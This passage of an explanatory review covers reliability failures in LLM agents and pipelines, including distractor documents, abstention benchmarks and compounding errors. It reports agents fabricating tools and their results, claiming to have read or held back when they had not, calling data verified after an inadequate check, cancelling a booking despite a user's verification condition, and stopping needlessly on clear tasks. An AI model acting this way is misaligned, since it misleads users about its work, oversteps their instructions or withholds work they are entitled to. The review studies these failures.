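| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 57.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 70.6 |
| Average of 14 models | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 75.4 |

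Distractors lowered the models' scores by 11.7 points on average. Twelve of the 14 models lost between 10 and 19 points and scored lower than they did without any documents. Ying and colleagues suggest that when a model receives documents, it often abandons a workable line of reasoning from its own knowledge and then fails to build a new one from the documents.

Part of the loss may come from a compression fault, a simpler cause than distraction. Some models could not take in all the documents, so the researchers cut long texts to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. If this limit applied to all the documents for a question combined, the distractors would have displaced evidence the models needed.

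GPT-5.2 lost only 0.3 points with distractors, while GPT-5.1 had lost 9.9. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher with distractors than without them. This suggests that the weakness isn't inherent in language models, and models released since then may show less of it. But Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6 points, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it handles distractors.

Even GPT-5.2 scored 12.4 points higher with the list of concepts than with the relevant documents, which suggests that a model can ignore distractors and still miss what matters in the right text.

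### When an agent can search again

An agent can correct a bad search by trying another query, and *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* tests how well this works. Its 800 documents include groups of up to 30 related ones, such as successive annual reports, so a search can easily return the right kind of document for the wrong year.

One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits for 2014 to 2019. The 2018 report covers only the first five years, so the agent also has to find the 2019 report. If it stopped after the 2018 report, it could add five correct figures and still give the wrong total.

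In the main setup, agents searched with BM25 and looked at images of the pages they found. The researchers classified 3,273 errors from a range of models. In 35.7% of them, the agent used the wrong document, and in 23.0% it had the right document but the wrong page. In another 28.8%, it reached the right page but answered wrongly, and in the remaining 12.6% it gave no answer.

Models vary widely around these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended up with the wrong document in 21.4% of all its attempts, compared with 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which more often misread the right page (8.6%). The better agents changed their queries more after a failed search, while the weakest model hardly changed them. A slightly reworded query is likely to return mostly the same distractors.

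The paper gives two accounts of what holds agents back. The researchers call retrieval the main bottleneck, but elsewhere they suggest that the best systems have largely solved retrieval and now struggle to extract the answer. The claim that retrieval is the main bottleneck rests on a test with people, who answered 82.2% of the questions correctly with the search tool and 99.4% when they were given the right pages. The best agent also reached 82.2%, but it might gain less than people do from having the right pages.

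The test with people also shows that selecting documents and using them are hard to separate. While searching, people sometimes overlooked a "not" or mistook the person who signed a document for the one who approved it. They made almost none of these mistakes when they had only the right pages. A reader's mistake on the right page may therefore come partly from the other pages the search returned.

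Models can fail even with exactly the right passages. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts, focusing on questions the models could not answer from memory. In one condition, the model received all the necessary passages at once and nothing else, which came to only about 750 tokens even for a question with four links. In another, the model searched step by step, revised its working hypothesis and decided when to stop.

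The step-by-step searches raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points, even though they could return irrelevant passages. But Astaraki and colleagues describe "distractor latch" runs, in which the model built the rest of its search on an irrelevant fact. In other runs, it retrieved all the evidence but failed to combine it.

The comparison also changes how much the model can reason, not just how it receives its evidence. A model that searches step by step has several chances to reason, whereas the model with ideal evidence had to answer straight away. Models without special training in reasoning gained the most, so some of the advantage probably comes from the additional reasoning.

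In *D²PLAN*, Luo, Wu and Feng (2026) examined why agents fail on questions that need several searches. They attribute 29% of failures to poor queries. In one example, the model left the original question's time limit out of a later query and so searched for the wrong target. They attribute another 63% to "reasoning hijacking by peripheral evidence", which sounds as if distractors caused nearly two thirds of all failures.

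The category is broader than its name suggests. It includes cases in which the model used irrelevant results without question, and cases in which it recognised them as irrelevant and rewrote the query several times but still found nothing useful. The second kind are search failures, and sometimes the collection didn't contain the answer at all. Gemini 3 Pro categorised each trace by its first error, and its labels agreed fairly well with human ones in a sample of 100.

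To reduce both kinds of error, Luo and colleagues divide the work between two models. The Reasoner breaks the question into smaller ones and writes the search queries. The Purifier reads the results and passes on only the information relevant to the current sub-question. If the results don't help, it reports this with a brief summary, and the Reasoner can try another query or change its plan. This also keeps old search results from piling up in the context window, where they can distract from the original question.

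On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that need several documents, adding the Purifier cut the average context from 5,180 to 1,883 tokens, and accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5%. Accuracy rose more on questions with five or more steps, from 13.0% to 20.7%. Both models had at most 7 billion parameters, so a stronger pair might gain more from the Purifier or need it less.

The Purifier also compresses the search results. It selects what to keep based only on the current sub-question, so it can drop a qualifier such as the six-month rule. A summariser with too narrow a goal can make the same mistake.

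## How an unclear request or finding becomes a definite action

A tool call has to be definite even when the request or the evidence behind it is unclear. Each field takes one value, and most tools have no field for a second candidate or a degree of doubt. In another invented example, the clerk writes on Wednesday 7 October, "Please book a repair for the coolant pump in hall 3 next Friday." The model looks up the pump and its purchase records, then fills in the booking form.

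| Field | What the model has to go on | Value in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | Hall 3 has two coolant pumps, CP-07 and CP-12 | CP-07 |
| Date | "Next Friday" could mean 9 or 16 October | 9 October |
| Payer | The warranty lasts 24 months; CP-07 is 11 months old according to the inventory and 26 according to the invoice | Supplier |

Two options in each field give eight possible bookings, and the model sends one. The tool checks that CP-07 exists and that a technician is free on 9 October, then returns "Booking 5521 confirmed".

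The tool would have returned the same message for CP-12 or 16 October, so the message is not evidence for or against the model's choices. If the model had a 60% chance of picking the right pump before the call, it still has a 60% chance afterwards. The model then tells the clerk, "I've booked the repair of the coolant pump in hall 3 for next Friday." This repeats the clerk's own words and doesn't mention any of the three choices. The booking record used in any later stage contains one pump number and no sign that there was another candidate.

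The step that picks CP-07 is not locally sound, because nothing supports choosing that pump over the other. But a reviewer who checks only whether CP-07 is a coolant pump in hall 3 will approve it. A careful check of this step alone could catch the fault, because the second pump is in the model's input, unlike the six-month exception that a summary left out.

### Ask, report or correct

The right response depends on what is unclear.

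| Problem | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Finalise the draft" could mean save it or send it | Name both readings and ask which one the user means |
| Missing information | The user wants the boarding pass for a booking but gives no booking number, and the inbox has several | Ask for the number |
| Conflicting evidence | The user puts a meeting at 2 pm, and the calendar has it at 3 pm | Report both times and ask which is right |
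| False premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | Explain that tigers don't lay eggs |

The first three examples come from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act. The tiger question comes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study of models with search tools.

A detail is missing only if the agent has no way to find it. In one task that Liu and colleagues describe, the user gave a booking reference, but the tool for checking the traveller needed the airline's internal number. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 entered the reference, got a "not found" error and gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the internal number first and completed the task without needing to ask the user.

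Conflicting evidence and a false premise can look alike, since in both cases something contradicts the user. They differ in whether the evidence settles the matter. The calendar might be out of date, so the agent can't tell whether it or the user is wrong. The facts about tigers aren't in doubt, so asking the user about them would be pointless.

An unusual instruction is not a contradiction. A user who tells the agent to ignore the normal policy has made a choice, and an agent that questioned every departure from routine would be tiresome to work with. Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude such instructions from their test of conflicting instructions.

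### Why models guess

Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right can expect p points from a guess and 0 from abstention, which here means declining to answer or asking for clarification. Guessing therefore never lowers its expected score. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from a guess is

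p − k(1 − p)

and guessing pays only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure.

Training can create the same incentive. Xie and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, often bases the reward only on the final outcome. Liu and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which standard training of this kind favoured good test-taking over honest communication. We can work out the direction of the incentive from the arithmetic, but not how much of a model's behaviour the incentive explains.

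Search can also encourage a definite answer, because it often returns a page that supports one reading of the question. A search for the capital of Georgia may return an article on Tbilisi when the user meant the American state. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, contained a false premise or lacked necessary context. The models answered once without search and once with up to ten Wikipedia searches. The table shows average percentages for each type of unanswerable question next to those for similar answerable ones.

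| Type of question | Right answers, no search | Right answers, with search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Missing context | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
| All | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

Search raised the rate of correct answers by 13.3 percentage points and lowered the rate of correct abstentions by 7.0 points. (The paper gives these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.) But one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in correct abstentions, since its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained slightly. Changes this small are uncertain because the language model that graded the responses agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.

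The row for missing context matters more for pipelines. Even without search, the models tended to pick one reading, and they answered nearly three quarters of the questions they should have asked for clarification on. Search made this somewhat worse.

Xie and colleagues report that models abstain more often when search results contain negative evidence, such as a page stating that the answer is unknown. The model can cite such a page as its reason for not answering.

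### Whether reasoning training makes it worse

Some researchers argue that training a model to reason at length weakens its ability to abstain. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on AbstentionBench, a set of about 35,000 unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025).

The support from Xie and colleagues is weak. They ran OpenAI's o4-mini with search at three levels of reasoning effort, and correct abstentions fell from 46.6% at the lowest level to 45.4% at the highest, a difference of about seven questions. Without search, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B abstained slightly more often than the ordinary version, but with search it abstained slightly less often.

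In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect on a related failure, the use of tools that don't exist or don't fit. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a request that a model could fulfil only with that tool, then withheld the tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing, but a model might instead make up a function for getting the current time, along with its result.

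This is fabrication rather than a choice between two real pumps, but in both cases the model cannot properly fulfil a request and produces something definite anyway. The table shows how often each model did this.

| Model | Version | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Standard | 62.5 | 99.7 |
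| Llama3.1-8B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8 | 50.7 |

The Qwen3 rows are the fairest comparison because they show the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning mostly had a modest effect. With no tool available, it added about 4 failures in 296 for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one. The only large increase was for the smaller model with an irrelevant tool.

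Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. Its failure rate without a tool rose from 34.8% to 41.4% when it learned to call tools directly, and to 90.2% when it learned to write out its reasoning before each call. They conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. But the model that reasoned first also learned the task far better, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.28, so it may just have picked up a stronger habit of calling tools. Training on mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the failure rate, which is better evidence that the problem isn't just a habit learned from tool-use examples.

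A reasoning model can, however, be better at abstaining than its predecessor. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5, a reasoning model, abstained correctly in 69.8% of the tasks that called for it, compared with 44.2% for the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in much besides reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement. The harm found in the study of invented tools may come from training that rewards successful tool use and gives no credit for stopping.

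### What agents do when they should stop

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether agents abstain when they should in simulated settings where a wrong guess can delete a file or cancel a flight. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 environments, such as flight booking and file storage. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a version with one change that gives it a reason to stop. For example, a request for a boarding pass includes the booking number, STN-48291, in one version and omits it in the other.

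The eight reasons to stop are missing details, ambiguous requests, conflicting evidence, contradictory instructions, risky requests, missing tools, broken tools and dangers the agent discovers along the way. Language models wrote the tasks and environments, starting from requests in eight earlier benchmarks. A program then ran the intended solution of each should-act version to confirm that it worked. Three of the researchers rated 94 to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, and outside annotators gave similar ratings to another 40 pairs.

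In about half of the pairs, the agent's task is to take an action, such as sending an email. For these, code checks whether the agent took the action, and GPT-5.4 judges from the final message whether it declined or asked. In the rest, the task is to report information, and the grade depends only on the final message. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

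The table gives percentages for eight of the 17 models. The last three columns show the share of pairs handled correctly for three of the eight reasons.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both | Missing detail | Ambiguous request | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
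| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 66.4 | 53.4 | 57.9 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 49.6 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 51.6 | 43.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 38.9 | 27.6 |

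Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are effectively tied, since each overall score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro completes more of the tasks it should, while Claude Opus 4.7 stops more often when it should. The scores for single reasons are based on only 30 to 39 pairs each, so small differences there mean little.

The abstention scores somewhat overstate how recklessly the agents acted. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no wrong action but was marked as failing because it never told the user about the problem. In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting. In another 2.6%, it carried out the action and then claimed to have held back.

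Newer models sometimes stop where older ones don't. In one task, Liu and colleagues removed the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash used a different tool and reported their findings as if they had read the application. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Claude models declined.

Another task partly reversed the pattern. The user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless it could verify the traveller, and the verification tool always returned an error. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cancelled anyway after receiving the same error several times. Claude Opus 4.7 also cancelled, after checking the traveller against the account record and never calling the tool.

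The averages also show that models can improve at tasks without improving at abstention. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of tasks where the agent acted correctly rose by 12.8 points, while correct abstentions fell by 8.7 points. DeepSeek's models followed the same pattern from V3.2 to V4 Pro. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem, and one case shows how a passed tool check can hide it. The models had to match two peaks in a user's heart rate with locations and symptoms. The location log placed the user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models questioned this. Some called a verification tool that compared only the times, then reported the data as verified. Others explained that the user was probably travelling. That is possible, since a car can easily cover 7 km in ten minutes, but these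 models didn't point out the discrepancy or let the user decide what explained it.

Liu and colleagues checked when the agent could first have noticed problems that emerge only from a tool's output. In 74% of the failures, the agent went ahead after the evidence had appeared in a tool result. They interpret this mainly as a failure to act on a known problem. The heart-rate case suggests another explanation, because the evidence was in the context window but the models may never have recognised it as a conflict. Premature commitment during compaction, where a summary records a guess as settled, would remove even that evidence.

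### How much caution costs

The easiest remedy is to instruct the agent to be careful. Liu and colleagues tried a mild instruction, which permits the agent to ask or decline, and a strong one, which requires it to check for specific problems and stop if it finds any. The table shows the effect of the strong version on three models. A needless stop means that the agent abstained from a task it should have completed.

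| Model | Instruction | Abstained correctly (%) | Needless stops (%) | Both versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 44.0 | 5.4 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 75.1 | 11.5 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 43.0 | 7.6 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 67.0 | 9.5 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.0 | 18.8 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 92.9 | 40.7 | 51.2 |

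The instruction greatly improved the two models that had rarely stopped, but it made Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, worse overall. The researchers wrote the strong version knowing the eight reasons in the test, so a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller gain.

An instruction can change how readily a model abstains without improving its ability to tell clear cases from unclear ones. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues use a method from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unclear tasks in which the model abstains, F the share of clear tasks in which it abstains, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

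d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unclear tasks from clear ones, and a lower c means it abstains more readily. With the strong instruction, d′ for Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, while c fell from 0.01 to −0.65, so the model became more cautious on clear and unclear tasks alike. For Gemini 3 Flash, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the instruction also helped it recognise which tasks were unclear.

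Half of the tasks in the benchmark require abstention, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only 5 in 100 requests required it, then at the rates in the table, the strong instruction would make Claude Opus 4.7 catch about 0.7 more of those five and stop needlessly about 21 more times. That is roughly 30 extra needless stops for each additional problem caught, compared with about four for Gemini 3 Flash.

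Other models respond less to instructions. Yin and colleagues trained a model to reason before each tool call, then told it not to use tools it didn't have. Its failure rate when no tool was available fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers had tried to prevent this loss by including pairs in which the tool was available and the model should have used it.

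### A rule for asking or acting

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to be right and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and Q the cost of asking, including the delay. If the user's reply settles the matter, the expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) × W

asking: Q

The agent should ask when (1 − p) × W is greater than Q, or equivalently when p is less than 1 − Q/W.

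Suppose only the choice of pump is in doubt, and the agent has the right one with probability p = 0.6. Sending a technician to the wrong pump costs €400, and asking the clerk costs €5. Booking without asking has an expected cost of 0.4 × €400 = €160, so the agent should ask. It should book without asking only if it is more than 98.75% sure of the pump.

Suppose the clerk just wants to see the pump's manual. Opening the wrong one wastes €2 of the clerk's time, and a question costs €1. With the same p, acting without asking costs 0.4 × €2 = €0.80 on average, so the agent should open the more likely manual and mention that there is another.

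The rule also explains what happens when scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers. A wrong answer and an abstention each score one point less than a right answer, so W equals Q and the threshold is zero. A model that follows the rule should then always guess.

The agent can often look for the answer itself before asking. If checking the maintenance log costs €0.10 and has a 70% chance of showing which pump is faulty, checking first and asking only if necessary has an expected cost of €0.10 + 0.3 × €5 = €1.60, compared with €5 for asking straight away. The agent can also reduce W by choosing an action that is easy to undo, such as a provisional booking that the clerk has to confirm.

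Each uncertain field raises the risk of a wrong action. If the agent has a 60% chance of choosing the right pump and a 70% chance of choosing the right date, and the two are independent, the booking has only a 42% chance of being right. One message can ask about both, so the effort of asking rises much less than the risk.

The costs can be roughly estimated, but p is harder to obtain. If the agent considers both pumps, it can recognise that it has little reason to prefer either. But if it takes the first lookup result without considering CP-12, it will estimate p as close to 1, and applying the rule will lead it to book the repair.

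## How the faults combine across a pipeline

Multiplying the chance of the right pump by the chance of the right date works for the clerk's booking because the two choices are independent. Pipeline stages usually depend on one another, because each one works on the output of earlier stages.

### From a rough estimate to an exact one

The usual estimate gives each of n steps the same probability p of being right and multiplies:

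Pr(all steps right) = pⁿ

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failed agent runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct drops below one half at 69 steps. They treat this calculation as only a baseline, because a step's accuracy can depend on what happened before it and because agents sometimes recover from mistakes.

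Let aₜ be the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right. Then the exact formula is

Pr(all steps right) = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

This holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. A pipeline can also succeed after a mistake, so

Pr(success) = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ + Pr(a step is wrong but the outcome is right)

"Right" has to mean right according to the full sources and the user's actual request, not just sound relative to the step's input.

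Developers often test each stage separately on good input, which gives an estimate of aₜ. The estimate is accurate only if the test input resembles what the stage receives in the pipeline when all earlier stages have gone well. These tests also don't measure how often later stages recover from an earlier mistake.

### Whether correlated errors make matters worse

It is tempting to think that a pipeline with correlated errors must be less reliable than the simple product suggests. For a chain in which every step has to be right, the opposite is true if each step's overall accuracy stays fixed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with overall accuracies p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

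Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of runs when their errors are independent, 85.5% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 90% when ρ = 1. The average stays at two errors per ten runs, but as the correlation rises, more of them fall in the same runs, so more runs have none.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. If each of two steps succeeds on one side of the coin and fails on the other, each has an accuracy of one half, and the product of their accuracies is one quarter. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half of the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds.

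Differences in task difficulty probably make step failures positively correlated. Suppose half of all tasks are so easy that no step fails, and the other half have an accuracy of 80% per step. The average accuracy per step is 90%, and multiplying that over ten steps gives a success rate of 35%. The true rate is 55%, because the easy tasks always succeed.

Positive correlation raises the failure rate when one step is a backup for another. If the second step can catch the first one's mistake, the run fails only when both are wrong. If each step is 90% accurate, both are wrong in 1% of runs when the steps are independent, but in 5.5% when ρ = 0.5.

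An early mistake that makes later ones more likely makes a pipeline less reliable by lowering the later steps' overall accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that positive correlation between step errors cannot alone explain why multiplying step accuracies greatly overestimates reliability. They measured step errors on chained questions and found a small positive correlation in one of four conditions. If a pipeline does much worse than the tests of its stages predicted, the more likely reason is that the stages are less accurate in the pipeline than they were in the tests.

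### A worked example with all three faults

In an invented example, a clerk forwards a long email thread and asks an assistant to book a pump repair and bill whoever has to pay. One email mentions that an outside contractor installed the pump, and the supplier has separate warranty terms for such pumps.

- The system summarises the thread. The summary keeps the mention of the contractor with probability 0.9.
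- The system searches for the warranty terms. It uses the right ones with probability 0.95, or 0.6 if the summary lost the qualifier.
- The agent acts. With the right terms, it bills the right party with probability 0.95. With the wrong terms, it stops and asks the clerk with probability 0.1, which counts as success, and otherwise bills the wrong party.

| Qualifier | Terms used | What the agent does | Share of runs (%) | Outcome |
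|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Right | Bills the right party | 81.2 | Success |
| Kept | Right | Bills the wrong party | 4.3 | Failure |
| Kept | Wrong | Asks the clerk | 0.5 | Success |
| Kept | Wrong | Bills the wrong party | 4.1 | Failure |
| Lost | Right | Bills the right party | 5.7 | Success |
| Lost | Right | Bills the wrong party | 0.3 | Failure |
| Lost | Wrong | Asks the clerk | 0.4 | Success |
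| Lost | Wrong | Bills the wrong party | 3.6 | Failure |

The probability of success follows in two steps:

Pr(right terms) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915

Pr(success) = 0.915 × 0.95 + 0.085 × 0.1 = 0.878

Multiplying the stage accuracies on good input, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, gives 81.2%. The pipeline's overall accuracy is higher because it sometimes recovers from an error, mostly when the search finds the right terms despite a poor summary.

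The pipeline fails in 12.2% of runs. About 32% of those failures (3.9% of all runs) begin when the summary loses the qualifier. A perfect summary would raise success only from 87.8% to 90.8%, which removes about 24% of the failures. In the other runs where the summary lost the qualifier, the search or the agent would have gone wrong even with it.

The loss of 3 points that a perfect summary would prevent is a product of three numbers:

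0.1 × (0.95 − 0.6) × (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.030

The 0.1 is the chance that the summary loses the qualifier. The first bracket is how much more often the search then uses the wrong terms, and the second is how much less often the agent succeeds with those terms. Halving any of the three factors halves the loss.

A developer can therefore offset some of the failures caused by a bad summary by changing another step. If the agent asked the clerk in half of the cases where it had the wrong terms, instead of a tenth, success would rise to 91.2%, slightly more than with a perfect summary. But the agent would have to detect that its terms were wrong. When the summary has lost the qualifier, the standard terms fit everything in the context window, so the agent has little reason to ask.

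### Why a stage can do worse in a pipeline than in a test

A stage that reads documents can do worse in a pipeline than it does alone, even when it receives the right documents. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave three open-weight reasoning models questions that need facts from several documents. They varied how long a model reasoned before its single search and made sure the search returned every necessary document. The longer a model had reasoned before searching, the worse its answers were. A separate test of the reading stage would miss this effect because it would normally start with the documents.

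The researchers attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other parts of the text as it processes each token. In the smallest model, longer reasoning reduced attention to the documents while the model was processing them. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that reasons at length without the facts probably also makes guesses, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those guesses from the effect of length.

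One proposed remedy places a copy of the search results before the reasoning as well as after it. On questions with four linked facts, this raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 5.9 to 14.6 on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the right answer. Placing both copies after the reasoning gave only 7.1, so the position matters more than the repetition. But the same model scored 15.8 when it received the search results before it began to reason, so for this model the remedy mostly made up for a loss that the step-by-step arrangement had caused.

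Two models that do equally well when tested on their own can also perform very differently in a pipeline. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, passages containing the decisive evidence for about 25 questions. Without search tools, each model answered correctly 89% of the time. With the same passages and the option to search, Qwen3.5 was right in 44 of 50 runs (88%), but Nemotron was right in only 21 of 51 (41%).

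In 19 of those runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. That failure is at least visible, unlike a wrong bill. Four more answers were right, but the scoring program rejected them because they used bold type.

A later stage can likewise fail to use an improvement in an earlier one. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of right documents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5. In another test, they put the right page at the top of the first list of results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs.

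A stage's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o planned the work for later stages, it introduced errors at a rate of 11% on one benchmark and 40% on another. A value of p from one kind of task may therefore be badly wrong for another. The paper also reports that pipelines without clear roles and checks were less accurate than a single competent model, and that more structured handoffs improved accuracy.

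### How much compounding explains

When an agent with many steps does worse than a simpler system, it is hard to confirm that compounding errors are the cause, even though they are an obvious explanation. In Narasimhan's test of questions about program code, for example, the agent's answer with Qwen 2.5 72B matched the verified result in 25.0% of 60 trials. The match rate was 58.3% with a more structured approach, in which the model only filled in a form with fixed fields and ordinary code turned the form into a query.

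The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% overall and calls this consistent with the gap. But 59% is close to the structured approach's result. The agent scored 25%, which would require about 75% accuracy per step. The study did not measure accuracy per step, and Narasimhan cautions that the compounding explanation is "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

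Other differences between the two approaches could explain part of the gap. The code that turned forms into queries covered every task in the benchmark, which gave the structured approach an advantage. The agent also wrote its answer as text, which is harder to compare with the verified result. A looser comparison raised the agent's score from 25.0% to 35.0%.

In some of the agent's failures, one fault seems to lead to another. For example, a tool returned a large result that was only partly relevant, and the agent reasoned wrongly from it in later steps. In other cases, the agent got the right result from a tool but misread it in the final answer, which is an error in a single step.

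### Whether one mistake leads to another

The clearest evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones comes from a simple task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

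To find the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier turns with invented ones that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors these turns contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model updated the total correctly, even from a wrong total, so the decline shows that earlier errors led the model to make new ones, not just to carry the old ones forward.

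Larger models still showed the effect, but Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the record also reduced the effect in models without reasoning.

This suggests that the effect may be weaker in current reasoning models, at least on simple tasks. But a model can ignore earlier answers only if it can work out the result from the original data, and a stage that receives only a summary has to rely on that summary.

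The information a model carries from step to step also seems more fragile than its handling of each item. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that inserting blocks of text into the context harmed a running counter far more than it harmed the processing at each step.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares agents' tool calls with a standard path for the task. After a call that left the path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, and the effect was stronger in failed runs. But leaving the path isn't always a mistake, and any detour that takes several calls would produce some of this pattern.

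Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next one harder, or the agent may have been working on a harder problem. Wang and colleagues point out that difficulty may explain part of most such associations, because nobody assigned the errors at random.

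Pagadala and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same questions with and without an earlier mistake. They first recorded wrong answers that each of four models gave from memory. They then asked the models again, this time supplying passages that contained the right answer. The prompt included either no earlier answer, the wrong answer stated confidently as the model's own, or a user insisting on the wrong answer. The table shows how much accuracy changed in the last two cases compared with the first.

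| Model | Own confident answer (points) | Insisting user (points) |
|---|---|---|
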